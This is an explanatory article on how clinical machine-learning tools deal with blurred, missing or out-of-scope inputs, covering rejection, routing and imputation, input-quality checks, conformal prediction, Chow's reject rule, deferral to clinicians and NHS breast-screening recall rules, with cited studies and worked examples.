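# Unreadable and missing inputs in clinical machine learning: rejecting, routing or imputing cases

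## What are unreadable and missing inputs, and what can a clinical tool do with them?

Clinical machine-learning tools take a patient's images or records and return something a doctor, nurse or patient can act on, such as a diagnosis or a percentage risk. Each tool expects its input in a certain form, but clinics often fail to supply it. For example, a photograph is blurred, a scan stops halfway, or nobody orders the blood test. A standard model still produces an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a drawback of ordinary models and surveys research, dating from 1970, on models that can abstain.

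A family doctor's practice might photograph the retinas of a woman with diabetes and get blurred pictures of one eye because a cataract clouds the lens. The practice might use IDx-DR, a program that checks such photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program in ten primary care offices. Of 852 people with a usable reference grading, 33 ended up with a message of insufficient image quality instead of a diagnosis.

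At a British breast screening unit, a radiographer normally takes four X-rays, two of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. A woman who finds the compression too painful may leave after three. Many AI products for mammography expect four images. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, looked at 39,890 people in a British mammogram database and found that 734 had fewer than four images.

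A 58-year-old man goes for a heart check. His doctor uses QRISK3, a British score for the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. One of its inputs, the cholesterol ratio, is missing because he has had no blood test. The demonstration calculator on the QRISK website lets the user leave it blank.

### How inputs fail

The blurred retinal image is an unreadable input because it arrived but is too poor to support a reliable result. The cause may be the patient's condition, such as a cataract, or the equipment. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of eye screening, found two studies that reported dirty camera lenses. The absent X-ray and cholesterol ratio are missing inputs, which the tool is designed to use but does not have.

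An out-of-scope input is readable and complete, but nobody designed or validated the tool for that kind of input. Breast implants, for example, show up as bright areas that can hide much of the breast. Goldring and colleagues found bright areas from an implant or other medical device in 2,605 people, about 6.5% of those they checked. Only 41% of the affected images carried the file label for an implant. Some of the rest presumably showed other devices, such as pacemakers, but staff also used the label inconsistently. A tool that relied on the label to screen out implants would therefore miss some.

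A tool designed for four images might exclude people who have more than four, as well as those who have fewer. People can have extra images because a very large breast needs several overlapping X-rays or because an X-ray was repeated. In the same database, 2,294 people had more than four images and 734 had fewer, together making up 7.6% of the sample. The researchers deliberately chose a sample rich in cancers, so the share in ordinary screening could differ.

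These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Retaking a blurred photograph may produce a sharp one, but a second X-ray of a breast with an implant will still show the implant, so a human needs to read it.

Some cases never reach the tool. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 programs that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built for its own radiologists. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. One stopped running because the description attached to a series of scans had changed and the routing software no longer recognised it, and the other because a change in the hospital's IT systems had stopped scans from reaching it. A reject option can't help here, since the program never runs. Before the team stepped up its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were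 waiting for them. But radiologists can notice a missing result only if they expect one every time. If a tool sends a message only for abnormal scans, the absence of a message could mean either a normal scan or a broken connection.

### Reject, route, impute or carry on

The woman who left after three X-rays may have a small cancer that would have shown up best on the fourth. What happens to her depends on how the developer and the clinic have set up the software.

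The tool may reject her case, which means it returns no clinical result and displays a message that there is none. Whoever is at the screen learns that something was wrong. The typical harm is delay, which lasts until somebody acts on the message.

If the software routes her case, the case goes to a named next step. For example, a radiologist might read the three images and decide whether to invite her back for the fourth. The radiologist learns that an image is missing, and so does she if she is invited back. Routing adds work and can mean a second painful appointment. As an indication of how long such work can take, Cook and colleagues report that specialists who prepared images of the neck and brain arteries took a median of 19 minutes with the program's output and 44 minutes without it.

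Imputing means replacing a missing input with an estimated, default or borrowed value. For this woman, the tool could use her X-ray from the last screening round. An old image cannot show a cancer that has grown since, so the typical harm from imputing is a wrong result. If the report mentions the substitution, the radiologist at least has a reason to doubt the result.

Or the tool may carry on as normal, scoring three images and printing the sort of result it would print for four, with no warning that one was left out. If it wrongly gives her the all-clear, nobody has reason to suspect the result, and in Britain her next routine screen is three years away. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* describes a similar failure in a small test of MedGemma 4B-it, a general medical model, on children's chest X-rays. Modest differences in how the X-ray had captured the child were associated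 with confident wrong answers, including some clinically important misses.

When a missing input is a number, imputing it and carrying on without it tend to be the same thing. A risk equation needs a value for every input, so a score calculated with the cholesterol box blank relies on some assumption about cholesterol. This is silent imputation if nobody tells the person using the score. Suppliers of the same score handle blanks differently. The help page *QRISK3 Calculator*, for software called Skyline, lists the cholesterol ratio among the items staff must enter to get a score. Full Health Medical's software also requires the ratio, but uses estimated data if blood pressure or body mass index is blank, according to its *QRISK3®* page.

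A tool can also give a result and disclose that some inputs were missing. England's programme of routine midlife health checks does not collect seven of the items that QRISK3 added to its predecessor, QRISK2. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) calls a score without them "limited" and instructs staff to warn patients that it may change once their full record is available. In the guidance's example, a man of 58 with severe mental illness who takes an antipsychotic scores 9.1% on QRISK2, which does not use either fact, and 10.4% on QRISK3, which puts him above the 10% threshold for being at risk.

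Imputation can still be appropriate in some cases. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* discusses a tool that calculated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthetic. The doctor could no longer ask the patient anything, so referring a missing value to the doctor would not have helped. The paper favours estimating the value on the spot from the patient's other data over dropping the item or inserting the population average.

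### A rejection needs a destination

Rejecting an image and routing the case are separate steps, because a tool can report poor image quality without anyone booking an appointment. If the practice has no plan for rejected images, the woman with the cataract goes home with no eye test, and her record may still show that she attended. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* makes the general point that a result has to reach the right person and lead to a clearly assigned action. It cites remote eye screening in which specialists reviewed the ungradable images (those too poor to grade for disease) as well as the ones the AI had flagged, which made the whole pathway more reliable. In breast screening, the case may be routed to a technical recall, a request to come back for new images because the first set was inadequate.

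A tool that rejects too many inputs can lead staff to screen cases before submitting them. *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* includes interviews with staff who used AI to read ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The software rejected some scans that they considered good enough to interpret. One clinician described sending only "the clearest and best images". The software cannot count the cases that staff hold back, so its figures will look better than the service really is.

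### Counting what the tool does

A few standard measures describe a tool that can reject. Suppose 1,000 people attend for screening and 100 of them have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports disease | 81 | 85 | 166 |
| Tool reports no disease | 9 | 765 | 774 |
| Tool rejects the case | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The reject rate is the share of submitted cases for which the tool returns no clinical result, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Coverage is the remaining share, 94%.

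Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Among the cases it read, that is 81 of 90, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, which is 765 of 850 among those cases, also 90%. Fewer than half of the 166 people it flags have the disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. At a lower prevalence, that fraction would be smaller.

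The 90% sensitivity leaves out the ten people with the disease whose cases the tool rejected. Whether anyone finds their disease depends on where those cases go next. The example's numbers are invented, but in the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people with insufficient image quality had the disease, compared with 198 of the 819 who got a result. Too few cases were rejected to tell whether rejected people are more likely to have the disease.

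A developer can usually lower a tool's error rate by making it answer only when its confidence is high, but this raises the reject rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, a curve that plots one rate against the other. According to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), designers can fix the coverage (the share of cases the tool answers) and minimise the errors, or fix the errors they will tolerate and maximise the coverage. Neither choice accounts for what happens to rejected patients unless someone includes those consequences in the calculation.

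### Why a value is missing

Whether imputation is safe depends a good deal on why the value is missing. Statisticians recognise three kinds of missingness, whose names are notoriously confusing.

Sometimes a result is missing for a reason unrelated to the patient, which is called "missing completely at random". *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a dropped test tube. People with missing results are then much like everyone else, but the same paper describes this as rare.

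Sometimes other recorded data explain why a value is missing. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, give the example of blood pressure, which doctors measure more often in older people and in those with heart disease, who also tend to have higher pressure. In their simulated data, the reading was missing for 80% of young people without heart disease and 10% of older people with it. Patients with no reading therefore tend to have lower pressure than the rest. But among people of the same age and heart disease status, those with and without a reading have similar pressures, so software can make a fair estimate from patients who match on both. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the chance that a reading is missing depends on age and heart disease.

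The hardest kind of missing data is "missing not at random", where whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, doctors are more likely to weigh patients who look overweight. If two patients have identical records except that only one was weighed, the other is probably lighter, so an estimate based on matching patients will be too high. Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that no test on the dataset can rule this out, because the test would need the missing values. Any argument for ruling it out has to rest on knowledge of how the clinic works.

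The Phoenix Sepsis Score rates organ failure in children with a suspected infection, and it gives 0 points for a test nobody ran, as if the result had been normal. This keeps a missing test from inflating a child's score and lets hospitals with fewer tests available use the score. In *Performance of the Phoenix Sepsis Score for in-hospital mortality*, 75 of 254 admissions had no result for D-dimer, a blood-clotting test.

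There is some sense in scoring a missing test result as normal. *Comparison of pediatric scoring systems for mortality in septic patients* points out that a doctor may skip a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, because the child does not seem ill enough to need it. The missing result then carries information about the child's condition, a pattern called informative missingness. But the paper also notes that a small child has little blood to spare for testing, and a result missing for that reason is not evidence of health. In a study of adults, *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*, more than a third of patients had no result for bilirubin, a measure of liver function. The researchers scored the missing results as normal and warned that the total scores probably understated how ill the patients were.

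### Who checks the result

An advisory tool gives its result to a clinician, who decides what to do with it. An autonomous tool's result takes effect without a clinician checking it. Official categories do not match this division exactly. The American Medical Association maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software presents relevant data, augmentative software derives something like a risk score, and autonomous software reaches its own conclusions. Autonomous software has three levels, and at the lowest a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation.

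In 2018, the US regulator authorised IDx-DR for use with no clinician interpreting the image. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for breast-screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, all remaining mammograms still go to at least one radiologist, and Vara's main study tested a different arrangement, in which radiologists read with the software's help.

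An autonomous tool depends heavily on its input gate, the checks that decide whether an input may reach the diagnostic model. If a blurred image passes these checks and the tool reports it as normal, no one reviews the image. With an advisory tool, a radiologist can see the blur and ignore the result.

That protection works only if the clinician can see what went into the tool, and a doctor looking at a risk score may see little more than a number. QRISK2 was advisory, but in April 2016 TPP, which makes the SystmOne records system, found that its built-in version had been misreading codes in patients' records. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, said that scores might have been too high or too low. A letter to doctors published by Pulse warned that they might have been inaccurate since 2009, and Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*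 reported TPP's estimate that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected. The error did not affect scores for which doctors had cleared the pre-filled boxes and typed in the details themselves.

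## How can a tool tell that it should not read an input?

An input gate usually needs several checks, because an X-ray can be sharp and still show the wrong breast. A full gate first checks the file and its header, the descriptive data stored with the image. A trained program then grades the image's quality, and another compares the image with those used to train the diagnostic model. The last check runs after the diagnostic model, because it uses the model's uncertainty about its answer.

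### The file and its header

Hospitals mostly store scans as DICOM files. The file header lists the type of scan, the view, the side of the body and the machine, and a few lines of code can compare these entries with what the tool accepts. A mammography tool might require the usual four images, taken on a type of machine on which the developer has tested it. This check takes little computation and also finds missing views, which the later checks tend not to detect because they examine only the images received.

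Headers are often wrong or blank, as with the inconsistent implant labels in the British mammogram database. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a Vietnamese collection of 3,000 adult chest X-rays whose headers gave the patient's age for 468 and the sex for 1,254. A tool for adults that required a recorded age would have rejected 84% of that collection, although every patient in it was an adult. Research collections often strip out personal details, so a working hospital's headers may be fuller. Developers still have to decide whether a blank entry should stop a case, and a strict rule can reject many suitable cases.

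Simple code can also check the image itself for gross faults. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, included a check that stops an image if its brightness hardly varies. This catches all-black images but little else. A scan that lost half its content in a file transfer would pass. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* tests more elaborate detectors on such scans, and on scans blurred by simulated head movements.

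### Grading the picture

For the second check, people grade images as usable or unusable, and a model learns to reproduce their grades. IDx-DR uses an algorithm of this general kind to report insufficient image quality.

The right quality grade for an image depends on its use. Kundu, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Vision Language Model-based Assessment of Clinical Quality and Usability*, worked with heart scans that doctors use to plan ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring small areas of tissue. A scan counted as usable only if it scored better than "poor" on motion blur, the outline of the left atrium and the place where the lung veins join it. Graininess alone did not rule a scan out, because a doctor can plan the procedure from a grainy scan if the outlines are clear.

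The best of their four models matched the radiologist's score exactly 65% of the time and was never off by more than one step on a four-step scale. A different model agreed with the radiologist every time on the simpler question of whether the scan was usable. But the team tested on only a fifth of its 60 image slices from 20 patients, or 12 slices from about four people, and a single radiologist supplied all the grades. The study shows that the approach is feasible, but a clinic couldn't rely on it yet.

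A quality grader can also pass a high-quality image of the wrong subject. Shahriyar and colleagues, who wanted to keep AI-generated chest X-rays out of research collections, graded image quality with MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model. It passed 12 of 20 randomly picked images from one generated set and 8 of 20 from another. When a second AI model first picked out the best-looking candidates, 19 and 17 passed. None of these images showed a real patient, so a good grade is not evidence that an image belongs to the person named on the file.

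### Comparing it with the training images

The third check, called out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs unlike the training data. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before producing an answer. A common kind of detector measures how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images and flags the image if the distance is large. The main advantage is that developers don't have to collect examples of every possible fault first.

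Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. One of their diagnostic models was trained to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on a standard type of brain MRI. For this model, they tested the detectors on three groups of images, each less like the training scans than the last. The first group was brain MRIs from a different scanner or with a different setting, the second was brains with strokes or large tumours and CT scans of the original patients, and the third was scans of hearts and abdomens. The researchers found that the detectors that do best on everyday photographs are probably a poor choice for medical images, so a developer can't simply reuse the best detector from another field.

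They also describe an earlier contest, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, in which results varied widely with the type of anomaly. They took this to mean that no current approach was robust enough for immediate clinical use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that these detectors catch stark outliers but consistently struggle with subtle changes in how a machine takes the image, even when the changes make the diagnosis less accurate. Subtle changes are the more common problem in a clinic, because hospitals often replace their machines, while people rarely send a knee image to a chest X-ray tool.

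### Conformal prediction

A detector produces a strangeness score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it with a mathematical guarantee. The developer sets aside some good images that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and scores them all. A new image then gets a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration images that look at least as strange) ÷ (number of calibration images + 1)

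Shahriyar and colleagues used 3,000 genuine chest X-rays for calibration and raised the alarm at a p-value of 0.05 or less, which meant that fewer than 150 of the 3,000 looked at least as suspicious as the new image. Their score measured how artificial an image looked, but the method can use any score. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of good images will set off a false alarm, however crude the score is, provided that the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. Roughly, exchangeable means that both sets come from the same mix of patients and machines, so that shuffling them together would make no difference.

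On new X-rays from the same American source, the alarm went off for 110 of 2,297 genuine images, or 4.8%, in line with the guarantee. On genuine X-rays from a collection at Indiana University, it went off for 568 of 957, or 59.4%. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it depends on an assumption that did not hold for the Indiana images.

Ordinary file compression also harmed detection. It shifted the scores, which changed the false-alarm rate, but a developer can correct that by recalibrating on compressed images. It also made genuine and generated images harder to tell apart, which changing the alarm threshold cannot fix.

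The guarantee covers only false alarms on good images, so a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while catching about 5% of the bad ones. It also doesn't cover the gate as a whole. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of good cases, together they stop about 18.5%.

Developers can also apply conformal prediction to the diagnosis. The tool then returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true answer for, say, at least 95% of patients. When the set contains both "disease" and "no disease", the tool has in effect rejected the case. The 95% applies to all patients together, including those rejected, so the error rate among patients who get a single answer can exceed 5%. If 600 of 1,000 patients get both answers, which can't be wrong, all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 400 who get a single answer, an error rate of 12.5%.

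The 95% is also an average over all patients, so the tool can do much worse for one group even when the average holds. Groupwise versions set a separate limit for each group. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) applies one to software that outlines organs or tumours, aiming to limit the errors that a reviewer never sees.

### Weighing an answer against a rejection

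A case that passes these checks reaches the diagnostic model, which typically returns a probability of disease. The final check is whether that probability is too uncertain to act on. The standard rule for deciding this comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and takes only a few lines to derive.

The patient has the disease with probability p. A negative call does harm only when the disease is present, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). A positive call does harm only when the disease is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Rejecting the case has a cost of C(reject) whether or not the disease is present. The tool should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

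Suppose a missed disease causes 100 units of harm, a false alarm 5 and a rejection 2, and let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Calling the case negative causes less expected harm than rejecting it when 100p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.02. Calling it positive causes less expected harm than rejecting it when 5(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.60. The tool should therefore reject cases with p between 0.02 and 0.60.

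| Probability of disease | Cost of calling it negative | Cost of calling it positive | Cost of rejecting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.6 | 4.97 | 2 | Negative |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Reject |
| 0.24 | 24 | 3.8 | 2 | Reject |
| 0.80 | 80 | 1 | 2 | Positive |

The band is lopsided because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. A tool that had to answer every case would switch from negative to positive at p = 0.048, where either answer has an expected cost of 4.76. At any other p, the better answer has a lower expected cost, so the tool should never reject if a rejection costs more than 4.76. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the standard version, in which every error costs 1 and a rejection costs less than 0.5. The band is then symmetrical, and the tool rejects whenever the probability of its most likely answer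 falls below 1 minus the cost of rejection.

No other rule has a lower expected loss than Chow's rule, as long as the losses are set correctly and p is the true probability. Real models only estimate p from data, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate for inexact estimates. If a model reports 0.01 for patients whose real risk is 0.05, it will clear patients it should reject.

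### Why a blank image can get through

Suppose a mammogram is so blurred that it carries no information about the breast. Even a perfect model could then only set p to the prevalence of the disease. If 0.6% of the women who attend have cancer, p is 0.006, as in the first row of the table, and the tool gives the woman the all-clear. Now suppose a retinal photograph is equally uninformative, in a group where 24% of people have the disease, about the prevalence in the IDx-DR trial. Here p is 0.24, and the tool rejects the case. The tool treats the two images differently only because one disease is more common.

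The arithmetic is correct, but it would also clear the woman before she was X-rayed, because p is 0.006 then too. She came because the screening programme had already decided that a risk of that size is worth an examination, and a blank image does not give her one. Chow's rule is a way to choose a decision from the available evidence. It does not test whether there is enough evidence to count as an examination, so a tool needs a separate check for that.

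If all the training images were readable, nothing in training determines what a real model should return for a blank image, and it might return 0.001 or 0.99. Gutbrod and colleagues note that models often show high confidence on unfamiliar inputs even when they are completely wrong. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, show how a fault can push a model towards the wrong answer. When they artificially brightened a photograph of a malignant skin lesion, the skin looked smoother and the lesion looked like a benign one. A threshold on uncertainty won't catch such a mistake if the model makes it confidently.

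### Risk–coverage curves

The harm of a missed cancer is hard to quantify, and many researchers avoid doing so by ranking cases by the model's confidence instead. They usually measure confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any answer, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls the canonical baseline. They then reject cases one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the error rate among those that remain. Plotting this error rate against coverage, the share of cases not rejected, gives a risk–coverage curve.

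Suppose a model reads ten cases and gets two wrong. If the errors are its two least confident answers, rejecting the least confident 20% of cases cuts the error rate from 20% to zero. If they are its two most confident answers, the same rejection leaves two errors among eight cases, and the error rate rises to 25%. Researchers often summarize the curve of error rate against coverage by the area under it, which is roughly the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

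A curve describes how one model performed on one set of cases. It is not a guarantee, because a different hospital's cases would produce a different curve. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) also points out that a model that makes fewer errors gets a lower curve, even if it is no better at recognising the errors it does make.

They also explain that a model can rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities. In a simulation, one model reported its true chance of being right, while a second squeezed the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1. The second was wildly overconfident, but it ranked the cases in the same order, so it separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. The two models therefore have the same risk–coverage curve but behave differently under Chow's rule. If a developer set the second model to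 reject anything below 90% confidence, it would never reject a case.

### How well do models recognise their own errors?

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and a test set of more than 42,000 retinal photographs. The more elaborate scores included one that combined several separately trained networks and another that used an extra network to predict whether the first was right. None consistently beat the simple baseline, which was the probability the model gives to its chosen answer.

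The baseline was of some use. On every set of images, a random correct answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But on most of the image sets, the baseline missed a large share of the errors even with false alarms on 20% of the correct answers.

Those images mostly resembled the models' training images. Bungert and colleagues ran harder tests by blurring, distorting and brightening images, using images from other sites, and leaving some types of lesion out of training. The figures below are areas under the risk–coverage curve for the simple baseline, in per cent.

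| | Familiar images | Corrupted images | New site or batch | Unfamiliar types of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |

The skin model appears to perform very well except on lesion types missing from its training. On those, it gets about half of the cases wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, and its confidence gives little warning. The most successful alternative runs each image through the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. On chest X-rays, this reduced the error measure only slightly, from 15.3 to 14.9 and from 23.1 to 22.1. Another method ranked first on unfamiliar skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on those from a hospital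 in Barcelona. The researchers concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures, meaning wrong answers that come with high confidence.

Software that outlines organs or tumours produces a confidence value for every pixel, so millions of values must also be combined into one score for the scan. A plain average can hide a small but serious error because most of the pixels are easy background. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested ways of detecting failures on CT and MRI scans and found that how the pixel values are combined strongly affects how many failed scans the software detects.

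Newer work tests models across real changes of hospital. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. At the new sites, the models still ranked patients fairly well, but the thresholds set at the first hospital no longer worked well. One model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found 1 of the 121 X-rays with the condition. A service that keeps the supplier's threshold could get a similar result even if no images are blurred or missing.

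The same study tested heatmaps, which colour in the parts of an image that influenced the model. Developers often offer them as a safeguard, expecting doctors to distrust an answer if the colour falls outside the chest. Adding heatmap information to the model's confidence improved error detection trivially at best, and at Hanoi it made one model's error detection worse. Confidence alone did better, but was only modestly useful. Keeping the more confident half of that model's positive findings at Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

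Some systems try to gather more evidence before abstaining. *MedHarness* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a controller that can accept a model's first answer, run further checks, revise the answer or abstain. On 512 skin images, retinal images and picture quizzes, it abstained 71 times and was right on 83.2% of the rest. A comparison system that ran every check and answered every case was right on 72.9%. The controller therefore gave about 65 fewer wrong answers and about 6 fewer right ones, which is a good trade if someone competent handles the 71 unanswered cases.

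### Learning to defer

In most of these studies, the developer trains the diagnostic model first and then adds the reject rule. Hendrickx and colleagues contrast this with training the two together, so that the model does not have to learn to classify cases it will reject anyway.

Learning to defer also accounts for the person who will receive the case. The training data include both a human reader's answer and the correct answer for each case, and the system learns which cases the human handles better. Chow's fixed penalty for rejection is replaced by one that varies from case to case. If the model is right on 90% of images of a certain kind, the system should hand those images to radiologists who are right on 95% of them, but keep them if the radiologists are right on only 80%, however unsure the model is.

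Suitable training methods find the best possible split of cases between model and human if they have unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This guarantee does not apply to a model trained on a few thousand cases. The theory also assumes that clinic staff read as well as the people whose readings were used in training, which may not be true of a new recruit or of anyone at the end of a long shift.

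A system that can only choose between the model and the radiologist has no good option for an unreadable image. If the image is hopelessly blurred, the radiologist can't read it either, so handing it over gains little and the system may well leave it to the model. The patient needs another image, so the developer has to add a retake as a third choice with its own penalty.

### Sending uncertain mammograms to radiologists

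A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested an uncertainty threshold on 41,469 screening mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The Radiological Society of North America, which published the study, reports the results in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI model scored each examination for the probability of cancer and measured its uncertainty about the most suspicious spot. If the uncertainty was low, the score alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the images, as they do for everyone in the ordinary Dutch programme. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labour in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022).

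The team chose its thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the test half, 61.9% of examinations went to the radiologists and the AI model decided the rest. This combination would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 if two radiologists had read every examination. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, mistakenly reports these rates as percentages, which would mean recalling almost one woman in four instead of about one in 42.

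The uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.96 at telling cancer from no cancer in the examinations it counted as certain and 0.87 in the others. Cancer was about equally common in both groups. Among the certain examinations, the model found 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists found 88.9%.

The AI model would have cleared one woman, aged 52, whose cancer the radiologists had caught. The first radiologist had called her right breast normal, the second had called it suspicious, and a further review led to her recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, which showed up as specks of calcium. The model gave her a score of 30 out of 100, too low for recall, and its uncertainty was low enough to count as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at her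 images. Two women with invasive cancers also scored too low for recall, at 40 and 44, but their uncertainty was high, so radiologists would have looked at their images.

One missed cancer in a test of this size is a respectable result, but the study reused old readings by radiologists who had seen every examination. Radiologists who see only the harder 62% might read differently. Verboom also told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations about which the AI model was uncertain, so sending those examinations to a person, though sensible, does not ensure a correct reading.

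### Who gets rejected

In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score. This did not disadvantage them, because two radiologists read their images, as is current practice for everyone. Where a rejection means a second trip to hospital, the same pattern would burden one group of patients more than others.

Rejection can also be unfair to the patients who do get an answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that rejecting the cases with the least confident predictions improves average accuracy but can widen existing gaps between groups. Even when accuracy improves for every group, it tends to improve most for the groups that already had the most accurate results. In some cases, a group's error rate rises.

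This may sound odd, but it follows from where the errors sit in the ranking. Invented numbers show how:

| | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors before rejection | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Patients rejected | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Errors among those rejected | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Errors among the rest | 15 of 810 (1.9%) | 18 of 70 (25.7%) | 33 of 880 (3.8%) |

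Rejecting low-confidence cases removes most of the model's errors in the majority group, where its confidence is low when it is wrong. But its wrong answers in the minority group have high confidence, so rejection there mostly removes correct answers. This can happen when a model learns a shortcut. For instance, if most patients with collapsed lungs in the training data already had a chest drain in place, the model may learn to detect the drain and then, with high confidence, miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

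A developer who looked only at the last column of the table would see errors fall by almost half and could overlook the minority group. Raising the confidence threshold would not help that group unless it went high enough to reject the confident errors. The 2020 paper also found that a model with smaller gaps between groups before any rejection can have smaller gaps afterwards, so it makes sense to start by reducing the gaps in the diagnostic model.

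## What do breast screening tools do with technical recalls and incomplete examinations?

Breast screening services had rules for rejecting inadequate images long before they had AI. The English rules set out who makes the decision, how staff record it and what happens to the woman afterwards. In the main screening studies, the AI tools are used to detect cancer, and people still do most of the image quality checks. A service that replaces some of those people with AI may unintentionally lose part of its quality check.

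### Who decides that an image is inadequate

The four standard images are two from above, called craniocaudal views, and two from the side, called mediolateral oblique views. Goldring and colleagues explain that cancers are often easier to see from above, while the oblique view covers more of the breast. Having both also reduces false alarms, because normal tissue that overlaps and looks like a lump in one view usually doesn't in the other.

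The radiographer checks the images first and can retake any that are blurred or badly positioned while the woman is still in the room. This is called a technical repeat. Under the English rules in *Guidance on collecting, monitoring and reporting technical recall and repeat examinations* (Blanks, Borrelli and colleagues, 2017), only qualified staff can make this decision, so trainees and assistants have to ask a supervisor.

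Two readers, either radiologists or specially trained radiographers, then look for cancer, usually after the woman has gone home. *Breast screening*, the national guidance on image reading, requires double reading in England. If the readers disagree about whether she needs further tests, a third reader or a small panel decides, in a step called arbitration. One reader can order a technical recall alone, however, and the woman then gets a new appointment without waiting for a second opinion on the first images.

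*Guidance for breast screening mammographers* (2025) lists the grounds for calling an image inadequate, including a missing part of the breast, the wrong exposure, and skin folds or objects that hide tissue. Some grounds depend on judgement, such as blur, which counts only if it is likely to hinder an accurate reading.

Under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, English services must keep technical recalls below 0.7% of the women who attend, and ideally below 0.2%. The equivalent limits for technical repeats are 2.0% and 1.2%. Under the guidance for mammographers, services should also investigate unusually low rates, because staff may be failing to record repeats or accepting poor images.

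A woman who misses her technical recall gets a second appointment. If she misses that too, the head of the unit writes to her and her family doctor to explain that she can't have a full result without adequate images. The programme does not count her as screened. If a tool gave the all-clear on the same inadequate images, she would count as screened and would not get that letter.

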